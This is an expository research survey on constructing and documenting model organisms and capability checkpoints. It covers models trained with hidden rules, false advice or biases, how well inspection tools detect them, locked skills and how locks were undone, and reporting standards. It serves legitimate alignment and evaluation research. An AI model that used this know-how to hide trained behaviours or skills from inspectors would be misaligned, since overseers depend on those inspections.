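Two checkpoints can meet the same target and still behave very differently on other tasks. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two versions of a small language model that other researchers had trained to give false baking advice, such as preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Both gave such advice about 71% of the time, but on ordinary questions one answered normally while the other kept repeating itself.

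An evaluator who knew only the 71% score would treat the two as interchangeable. Unlike most models that evaluators test, the damaged version cannot hold a conversation, so it is a poor substitute for them. An elicitation method that relies on questioning the model could fail on it for reasons unrelated to baking.

### Five measures of a model organism

Wang and colleagues propose comparing each organism with its base model on five measures:

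- how often it shows the intended behaviour, and whether it does so only under the intended conditions
- its knowledge, using MMLU
- its conversation, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers an AI judge scores
- whether an AI judge can tell its written reasoning on school mathematics problems from the base model's
- whether the change in its internal activity on ordinary web text gives away what it was trained to do

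A review of 11 earlier projects found that all reported how often the intended behaviour occurred, but only four reported a test of knowledge, and none fully reported on general conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training could install a behaviour with less damage by recreating 80 model organisms that another team had made from Gemma-2-2B using SFT. Each organism follows a hidden rule when asked whether to buy a car, such as saying yes only if the car dates from 2010 or earlier. They trained each new version from the same base model with preference training until it followed its rule at least 95% of the time on new examples, the same threshold the original team had used. The table gives the range of averages across four levels of rule complexity.

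| Measure | Base model | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.6% | 54.6–56.3% | 55.2–56.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.5 | 5.9–6.7 | 6.9–7.1 |
| Judge's accuracy in identifying the reasoning (50% is chance) | 50% | 76–78% | 53–58% |

With SFT, more complex rules harmed conversational ability more, with MT-Bench scores falling from 6.7 for the simplest rules to 5.9 for the most complex. Comparing organisms with easy and hard behaviours may therefore also mean comparing models with different general ability.

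Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. Among the organisms that reliably showed their bias, those made with preference training kept 88–99% of the base model's accuracy on general medical questions, depending on the bias, while those made with SFT kept 74–89%. The reason is unclear. Preference training discourages the model from moving far from its base, but adding a similar penalty to SFT preserved hardly any more medical accuracy.

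They also tried interpolating the weights between each preference-trained model and its base, keeping a fraction q of the change from training. In one of these models, lowering q raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's. The bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as it had before interpolation, but at q = 0.6 or below it no longer met the required rate.

Merging raised the average combined score only slightly for each of the three biases, from 0.958 to 0.970, from 0.982 to 0.987, and from 0.980 to 0.983, where the base model scores 1. Only 58 of the 315 merged models showed their bias reliably enough to count, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged ones. Preference training accounts for most of the improvement over SFT.

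### Does general ability change what an inspection finds?

These differences matter if they affect the results of experiments on the organisms. Wang and colleagues tested this with several inspection methods, including the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into the words the network would be most likely to output if processing stopped there.

The logit lens was tested on 19 organisms with odd habits, such as giving false baking advice. It revealed more words related to the habit in organisms with higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But this mostly reflects a difference between two training methods. A randomly chosen preference-trained organism scored higher than a randomly chosen SFT one 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% of the time on the logit lens measure. The training method could have affected both results even if general ability had no effect on what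 the logit lens revealed.

The car-buying organisms show that such a correlation can be misleading. Among the 80 originals, an AI investigator recovered the hidden rule more accurately from organisms with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores. So did an investigator that had no inspection tool and saw only ten yes-or-no answers. Those answers followed the rule regardless of the organism's general ability, so that ability can't have helped. The likely explanation is that simple rules are easier to guess and that training a model to follow them harms its general ability less. When Wang and colleagues controlled for rule simplicity, the correlations disappeared.

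Comparing the original and retrained versions of the same organism avoids this problem because both follow the same rule. The logit lens improved most where retraining had restored general ability the most. Changes in the four general measures explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. Only one of the eight other methods showed a link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and leaving out a single organism could remove it.

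Among the medical model organisms with a racial bias, a related inspection method revealed more about those with better medical accuracy. Among those with a gender bias, it revealed less about the ones that were better at conversation. General ability may therefore affect an inspection, but an evaluator can't assume that it always helps.

### The same solve rate with different failures

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) produced checkpoints that solve about the same share of hard programming problems but fail in different ways. In competitive programming, a program must give the right answers and stay within time and memory limits. A program that tries every possibility may work on short inputs but exceed the time limit on longer ones.

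In one experiment, researchers started several RL runs from the same SFT checkpoint and varied only the tests a program had to pass to earn a reward. The loosest reward used only tests with an input length below 100, and the strictest used all the tests. They then evaluated every model on new problems using the full set of tests. The loosely rewarded models more often exceeded the time or memory limit, while the strictly rewarded ones more often gave wrong answers or crashed. The solve rate on hard problems hardly changed.

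A program that exceeds its time limit may also be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave such programs 100 times as long to run, 16–40% passed every test.

Two checkpoints with the same score can respond very differently to a change in the limits. Suppose both solve 40% of problems. The loosely rewarded checkpoint is too slow on another 40% and wrong on 20%, while the strictly rewarded one is too slow on 10% and wrong on 50%. If a longer time limit lets 30% of each checkpoint's slow programs pass, their scores rise to 52% and 43%.

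Two RL runs are enough to produce a whole series of such checkpoints:

w = (1 − α) · w_loose + α · w_strict.

Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two checkpoints, as described earlier. Values outside that range extrapolate, so α = 1.5 goes past the strict checkpoint by half the distance between them. For a model with 32 billion weights that could run Python code, the solve rate stayed nearly constant from α = −0.5 to 1.5, while the kinds of failure kept changing. At more extreme values, the model often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer, and the solve rate fell. A 7-billion-weight model had a narrower usable range.

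The checkpoints also solved different problems. With ten attempts per problem at each value of α, 24.4% of the hard problems were solved at every value, 28.5% at none and 47.2% at only some. Sampling noise explains part of this variation but not all of it, because checkpoints with neighbouring values of α shared more than 80% of their solved problems, while those furthest apart shared about 55%. Splitting 250 attempts among five of these checkpoints solved 3.3% more problems than giving them all to the best one, although the researchers chose the five using the same problems.

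The trade-off appeared only near the limit of what each model could do. The 32-billion-parameter model showed it on hard problems, but the smaller model already showed it on medium ones. So two checkpoints that differ mainly in their kinds of failure on one set of problems may not differ that way on an easier set.

### The case for a single scale

One number can still summarise ordinary models well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a capability C_m, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores with the formula

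score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. This figure measures how well the formula fits the data used to build it, and fitting that data is easier than predicting new results. A better test used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability numbers explained 85% of the variation in these horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

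A single scale also lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This is useful because new models soon score close to 100% on older benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

Models with almost the same index can have very different strengths. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B had an index value of 104.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had 104.2, but Falcon solved about a quarter of a set of school mathematics problems and Qwen solved about two-thirds. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that involves images. They cite Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found a second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

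The index is also a poor way to specify a capability checkpoint because it takes each model's highest score across settings. It doesn't describe a model with fixed tools and a fixed token budget, and it can't show how much repeated attempts would help.

### How many abilities are there?

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others, and in the other, a single ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common.

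Most studies fall in between, but they disagree about the number of factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 using 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule used to decide whether to keep another factor.

Zhu analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a July 2026 leaderboard. One component explained 79% of the variation in scores, and a standard test supported keeping only one factor. Zhu then predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work from the other 11. With the best linear methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by only 0.037, on scores scaled to a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted scores better than three.

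If a single scale described competence, the more capable model should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise. With several factors, one model can lead on coding and another on mathematics. A demand-based scale also rates how much of each ability an individual task requires. It predicts that a model will usually fail a task that requires more of some ability than the model has, even if the model is strong overall. This is closer to what a designer of capability checkpoints needs than Ho and colleagues' scale, which uses only benchmark averages, because pass@k depends on the success rate on each task.

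### Why an altered checkpoint may not fit the scale

A scale can work well across released models because developers tend to improve many abilities at once. Newer models usually have more training compute, better data and better methods, all of which raise most scores together. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half of the variation in the main factor.

This doesn't show that the abilities depend on one another within a model. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but learning new words doesn't make a child taller. Similarly, developers can change one of a model's abilities and leave the others almost untouched, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering specialised biology out of the training data.

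Suppose a model scores 73% on each of 20 benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, and filtering its training data then reduces one of the scores to zero. The single capability number that best fits the results falls only slightly, from one that predicts 73% on every benchmark to one that predicts 69%. The new prediction is 4 points too low on the 19 unaffected benchmarks and 69 points too high on the one the filtering targeted.

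Zhu and Ho and colleagues studied released models, so their results don't show how badly a scale fits deliberately altered ones. The fit may depend on how the model was made. An early checkpoint from an ordinary training run might fit reasonably well if its abilities were all developing together, but a filtered or locked model probably wouldn't.

A designer can use the scale to look for unusual strengths and weaknesses. The designer fits the benchmark difficulties and slopes on ordinary models, estimates the altered checkpoint's capability from its general scores, and compares the scores that capability predicts on the target tasks with the actual scores. A large gap shows that the alteration was selective.

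### Describing a checkpoint by a profile

A competence profile replaces the single score with several measurements.

| Entry | What to measure |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | Success in one attempt at the target tasks |
| pass@k | Success in k attempts at the same tasks, for a stated k |
| Depth | How success changes as tasks need more steps or the agent may use more rounds of tools |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on the facts that the target tasks require |
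| General ability | Scores on a broad test and in ordinary conversation |
| Failure types | The shares of failed attempts that are wrong, too slow, cut off, badly formatted or refused |

One checkpoint is stronger than another only if it is at least equal on each of the first five entries in the profile and better on at least one. Failure types have no natural order, since whether a slow program is better than a wrong one depends on how the program will be used. They still belong in the profile because they help predict what a longer time limit, a better prompt or more training would change.

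Many comparisons will have no winner under this rule. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, 450 steps of RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on held-out problems, so neither the trained model nor its base is stronger. If two checkpoints differed at random on five unrelated entries, one would lead on all five only about 6% of the time. Real entries are often related, so clear winners should be more common. Someone who must choose one model can still rank candidates by the entry that matters most for the job.

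The rule also needs a margin within which scores count as equal, because two measured scores almost never match exactly. If two checkpoints both score 70% on a general test with 200 questions, the 95% interval for their difference is about 9 percentage points either way, so one could still be considerably better. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 4,000 questions, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right.

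### Comparing matched pairs

A researcher can test whether one entry affects an experiment by comparing two checkpoints that differ only in that entry. Some of the methods already described can provide a starting point for such a pair.

| Entry that should differ | A way to make the pair |
|---|---|
| pass@k | Average an early and a late checkpoint until pass@1 equals that of the late one |
| Knowledge | Train one model on all the data and another without the documents on one subject |
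| General ability | Install the same behaviour with SFT and with preference training |
| Failure types | Reward one model on short tests and the other on all tests |

None of these methods guarantees a match on the remaining entries. For example, preference training also made the organisms' written reasoning more natural, so a difference between the two versions might come from that rather than from their general ability. The researcher has to measure the full profile of both checkpoints and may need to try many candidates to find a close match. Depth is especially hard to isolate, because a model that handles longer tasks better will usually have a higher pass@1 on any set that includes them.

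A single pair of checkpoints can also differ in something that nobody measured, so it is safer to make several pairs by different methods. For example, a researcher could create a difference in knowledge in one pair by filtering the training data and in another by unlearning. If an elicitation method works better on the more knowledgeable model in both pairs, knowledge is a plausible explanation. If it does so in only one pair, the way the researcher made the checkpoints may be responsible.

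## What a report must say about construction

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method can change what an inspection finds in models with the same behaviour. They used seven training methods to make 61 model organisms, adjusted the training so that organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, and tested how well several inspection methods could identify that behaviour.

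### The same habit, installed in seven ways

Each organism had one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. Both starting models were small and open, with about 1 billion weights each.

One method, integrated training, repeated the model's original preference training with less than 2.5% of the examples changed or added to install the habit. The other six trained a finished model further, using preference training, SFT on example answers, or SFT on documents that mention the habit, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

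Most organisms ended up within 6 percentage points of the integrated version with the same habit, but the inspection results varied far more. The table covers five organisms that mention submarines. The last column gives the average probability that the logit lens assigned to habit-related words when the team applied it to the change training made to the network's last layer.

| Training method | Mentions submarines when relevant | Probability of related words |
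|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Later preference training, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Later preference training, habit data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| SFT on answers, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| SFT on answers, habit data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The organism in the last row was by far the easiest to read at the last layer but the hardest one layer earlier, where the probability was 0.3%.

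The team also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. With its help, an AI investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in organisms made with integrated training. No method consistently produced the organisms that were easiest to inspect. Across eight comparisons, adding unrelated data clearly reduced the oracle's success in two, clearly increased it in two, and made little difference in four.

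Szablewski and colleagues then made 96 more organisms by distillation, training fresh models on the answers of existing organisms or of models instructed to show the habit. When the teacher was a trained organism, the oracle's success rate averaged 16.3%. Some of these distilled models showed their habit about 10 percentage points less often than their teachers, but most were much closer. The difference in how often they showed the habit therefore probably explains little of the drop in the oracle's success rate.

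Training randomness had a smaller effect. The team trained the cake organisms three times with the data in different orders, and the inspection results changed little. But the inspection methods mostly did badly on this habit, which left little room for variation. The behaviour varied more: one method gave rates of 29.7%, 24.1% and 23.0%.

The study shows that models matched on one behaviour can still differ when inspected. It doesn't test whether capability checkpoints with the same pass@1 and pass@k respond differently to elicitation. Tan and colleagues' locks support the inference that they do, since an edit that opened most of the fine-tuned locks never opened the rerouted ones. The study's organisms were also small and had habits rather than hidden skills. The team took only one answer per prompt, so organisms with the same average rate may have had different rates on individual prompts.

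### The construction record, field by field

A construction record describes how a designer made, selected and measured a capability checkpoint. It should be detailed enough for someone with the right resources to repeat the work, and for other readers to at least tell which explanations of a result have not been ruled out.

A report must first identify the exact starting weights by a version number or a hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file changes). A public name is not enough because it can refer to more than one version, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. The starting model also matters because, when Szablewski and colleagues changed it, the ranking of training methods by ease of inspection sometimes changed.

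The next field is the method and its dose. For a trained checkpoint, the dose includes the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate. For a filtered one, it is the filter's threshold, and for a damaged one, it is the amount of noise or the layers deleted. The label "preference training" alone would not distinguish two very different cake organisms. One was trained on 2,688 examples, all about cakes, and repeated the false facts 28.5% of the time. The other was trained on 378,301 examples, of which about 2.4% concerned cakes, and repeated them 30.6% of the time.

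The designer should also describe the training data and anything withheld from it. Szablewski and colleagues made some submarine organisms from rewritten existing conversations and others from newly generated ones, which were generally harder to inspect. After finishing their experiments, they found that about 36% of one dataset they had used as unrelated data was duplicates. Because they named the dataset, readers can take this into account. If data was withheld, the designer should provide the filter itself and estimate how much relevant text it missed.

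A report should list the random seeds, discarded runs and selection rule together, because when a checkpoint is chosen from many candidates, its score may be due to luck. The same applies to prompts and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also advises them to tune on one set of test questions and report results on another.

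The record must also include the tools, interaction depth, token budget and temperature. Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, tested how well agents ration a limited number of tools. They ran two GPT models with reasoning switched off, because their interface rejected tools when reasoning was on. In the most demanding condition, a cap of 300,000 tokens ended half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 sessions. A reader who didn't know about these settings could mistake their effects for limits of the model. The record should also name the company or software that runs the model, since the International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

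For each task, the designer should give the number of attempts and the number of successes, so that anyone can calculate pass@k or check the histogram of p. As in the specification, the designer should say whether the results extend beyond the listed tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that benchmark reports can conflate different notions of performance.

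How the designer checked success matters more for pass@k than for pass@1. If an automatic judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, a true pass@1 of 5% rises to only 6.9%. But a task the model can never solve would appear to have a pass@100 of 87%, if the judge's errors are independent. Szablewski and colleagues compared their AI judge with labelled examples and found it was right 99% of the time on cake facts and 89% on Italian food. For a capability checkpoint, the record should give the rate of false acceptances separately from overall accuracy, along with the score expected from guessing.

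The last measurements are the competence profile and the recovery tests. The designer should describe the training used in each recovery test and give the results for a comparison model that lacks the skill. If nobody ran a test, the designer should state that in the record, because a blank entry could also mean that the designer ran it and left out the result.

### Acceptance criteria fixed in advance

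A designer who decides what counts as success after seeing the results can make almost any checkpoint look suitable. The record should therefore include the acceptance criteria and the date the designer fixed them.

The competence gates in *AllocBench* are a good example to follow. In each session, an agent faces 60 maths problems of eight types and can write at most three reusable scripts. Some types come up much more often than others, so the agent does better if it waits for a type to recur before writing a script for it. An abstract version replaces the problems with coloured balls, and the agent chooses up to three colours to collect.

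Wang and Xu wanted to show that models can ration their choices in the abstract version but fail to do so when writing scripts. A model that rations badly in both versions would say nothing about this. Before collecting data, they therefore set conditions that each GPT model had to meet in the abstract version:

- It had to complete all 24 sessions.
- It had to make at least 2.5 of its three choices per session on average.
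- It could make no more than 50% of its choices the first time a colour appeared.

GPT-5.4-mini made 15% of its choices at first sight, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 24%. Both used all three choices in every session. When they had to write working scripts, they made 88% and 100% of their choices at first sight, respectively.

They also set a threshold in advance for confirming the effect. In an intermediate version, where the agent had to write code but the code did not have to work, at least 80% of the scripts had to come at first sight. GPT-5.4-mini reached 85%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 39%. Because they fixed the threshold beforehand, a reader can see that the stronger model missed it and showed the full effect only when its scripts had to work.

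The original plan for the gate included a fourth condition, which compared the models with a statistical strategy. The paper's main description leaves this condition out, but a footnote discloses the omission and reports that both models passed. Designers of capability checkpoints should likewise disclose any change to a criterion and report the result, even if the change makes no difference.

Wang and Xu also set fixed rules for repeating a run. They could retry after a technical fault at the provider, but unusable answers from the model stayed in the results. This is especially important for a checkpoint that rarely succeeds, because selectively repeating failed attempts would raise its apparent pass@1.

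### What existing standards leave out

Published standards cover how a model is measured much better than how it is built. Model cards, introduced in 2019, are short documents that describe a model and its test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls them the most widely adopted format, but notes that developers' reports often omit basic details of how the tests were run.

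STREAM, developed in consultation with 23 experts, is a more detailed checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results and the quality of the grading. It also covers what evidence would disprove the developers' conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance.

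The International Network's guidance adds sampling settings, the provider, discarded settings and how evaluators combine repeated attempts. It calls for keeping full logs, which evaluators could use to calculate success counts for each task, but it doesn't call for publishing those counts. It focuses on tests of existing models and leaves most questions about agents to other documents.

Neither document has a field for the training method and dose, the data withheld, the training seeds, the rejected checkpoints or the recovery tests. This is reasonable for their purpose, since an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually doesn't know these details. But the designer of a capability checkpoint does, and other people's conclusions may depend on these details.

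Other work in progress could fill part of the gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) is closer to a construction record because it covers documenting datasets and models themselves, but it was an outline for public comment.

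Adding fields helps only if people fill them in. *Evaluation Cards* examined 101,843 results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting. Leaderboards, company blogs and papers also use incompatible formats.

### A worked example

The following record is invented. It describes a checkpoint that writes short programs and has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 90%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
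| Starting weights | An open base model with 8 billion weights; version number and file hash attached |
| Method and dose | SFT on 12,000 correct programs, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 32 examples per step; stopped after 80 steps |
| Data withheld | All programs that need more than one function; a manual check of 500 training examples found 3 that the filter had missed |
| Acceptance criteria, fixed before training | pass@1 of 4–6%; pass@100 of 87–93%; no success in 200 attempts on at most 5% of tasks; general knowledge within 3 points of the starting model |
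| Seeds and selection | 3 seeds with 8 saved checkpoints each; 16 attempts per checkpoint at each of 100 screening tasks; the closest match went on to the full test |
| Rejected after the full test | 1 checkpoint, with a pass@100 of 84% |
| Settings | No tools; one answer of up to 4,000 tokens; temperature 0.8; 16-bit weights |
| Attempts and successes | 200 independent attempts at each of 500 new tasks; 5,003 successes in 100,000 attempts; no success on 20 tasks; counts for each task attached |
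| Check of success | At least 30 hidden tests per program; a manual review of 300 accepted programs found no false acceptances; guessing scores about 0% |
| Depth | pass@1 of 8% on the 167 tasks that need two functions and 3.5% on the 333 that need three |
| Knowledge and general ability | 61% on a broad knowledge test (starting model 62%); conversation not tested |
| Failure types | 71% wrong output, 14% crashed, 9% too slow, 6% cut off |
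| Recovery test | After SFT on 256 programs with several functions, pass@1 rose from 5.0% to 7.4%; the starting model rose from 1.0% to 3.2% |

The checkpoint gained 2.4 points in the recovery test and the starting model gained 2.2, so this test provides no evidence of a much stronger hidden skill. Other researchers can see from the entry on conversation that they should not rely on the checkpoint for elicitation methods that involve questioning the model.

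The 20 tasks with no successes may still be solvable, since 200 failures on a single task are compatible with a pass@100 of up to about 78%.

Readers can also use the counts to judge how far the result extends beyond the listed tasks. The pass@100 estimate is the mean of 500 values between 0 and 1, one for each task. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind and the mean is 0.9, its standard error for new tasks of that kind is at most about 1.3 percentage points.

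### How construction changes the conclusion

Suppose a researcher tries an elicitation method on this checkpoint and on four others with the same success rates but different origins. For each checkpoint, pass@1 either rises to 40% or stays at 5%.

| How the designer made it | If pass@1 rises to 40% | If pass@1 stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped training early | The method made rare successes more reliable or taught the skill; the same method on the starting model would help to tell which | The method may be weak, or the model may have little more ability to draw out |
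| Ablated by filtering the training data | The method probably supplied the missing knowledge or helped the model to infer it | The knowledge may be missing, so the failure says little about the method |
| Ablated by unlearning | The method may have reversed the suppression; comparison with a model that never had the knowledge can rule out new learning | The method may be too weak, or the knowledge may be gone; a relearning test is necessary |
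| Removed a necessary tool | The model found another way to do the task, or the restriction leaked | This is the expected result, and the method may still work on other models |
| Locked a skill with a measured pass@1 of 80% | A prompting method recovered part of the hidden skill; a training method may also have taught some of it | The method missed a skill that the model has |

Failure has a clear meaning only for the locked checkpoint. Its success rate with the lock open also lets readers measure how much the method recovered. If that rate is 80%, a method that raises success from 5% to 40% closes 47% of the gap.

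How a checkpoint was built matters much less when the question is only about the number of attempts. If all five checkpoints have the same success rates as the one in the worked example, each will succeed at least once on about 21% of tasks when given five independent attempts per task. An evaluator who wants to know how often a five-attempt test misses a capability could use any of these checkpoints. The differences in construction become important when someone changes the prompt, trains the model further or inspects its internal activity.

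### Cost, hazardous detail and contamination

Full records can be expensive. The invented example required 238,400 attempts, including the screening and the rejected checkpoint. These would cost about $2,400 at one cent each, but about $477,000 at $2 each, a plausible price for an agent. The International Network acknowledges that many evaluators have limited resources and leaves open what they should prioritise.

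Most of the construction fields take almost no work to report, because the designer already has the starting weights, training settings, seeds and selection rule. To reduce the work, the designer has to measure less. Running 20 attempts per task instead of 200 on the 500 tasks would take a tenth of the compute for the final test and still give pass@1 on those tasks to within about 0.4 points. The designer would then have to predict pass@100 from a fitted distribution and label it as a prediction.

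Making several versions of a small model can also take little computing. Szablewski and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 250 hours on single high-end chips. Models large enough to have dangerous skills would need far more.

A second objection is that a complete record could help someone do harm. For example, a malicious user could use a list of the documents filtered out of biology training data to work out what to put back. Keeping a locked model's password secret offers little protection once the model is published, because Finke and colleagues largely undid a lock with 64 steps of unrelated training.

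Publication can also spoil later experiments. If the tasks and their solutions appear online, developers may train future models on them, and those models would then do better on these tasks than on similar new ones. A future model might also learn the passwords or the published descriptions of the tests. The International Network advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

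Tiered disclosure deals with both problems by giving some readers more detail than others. Everyone can see the starting model, the type of method, the dose, the settings, the selection rule, and the success counts listed by anonymous task number. Researchers who agree to keep the material private can also see the tasks, transcripts and passwords. An independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives any details too dangerous to share more widely.

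McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for dangerous-capability tests, in which developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. For a capability checkpoint, the third party should state which fields it checked and whether it reran any measurements. It can confirm that the record is complete by reading the designer's files, but it has to run new attempts to confirm the success rates.

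The designer can also publish a hash of the private task list. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but a researcher who later receives the list can use it to confirm that the list has not changed since the original measurements.
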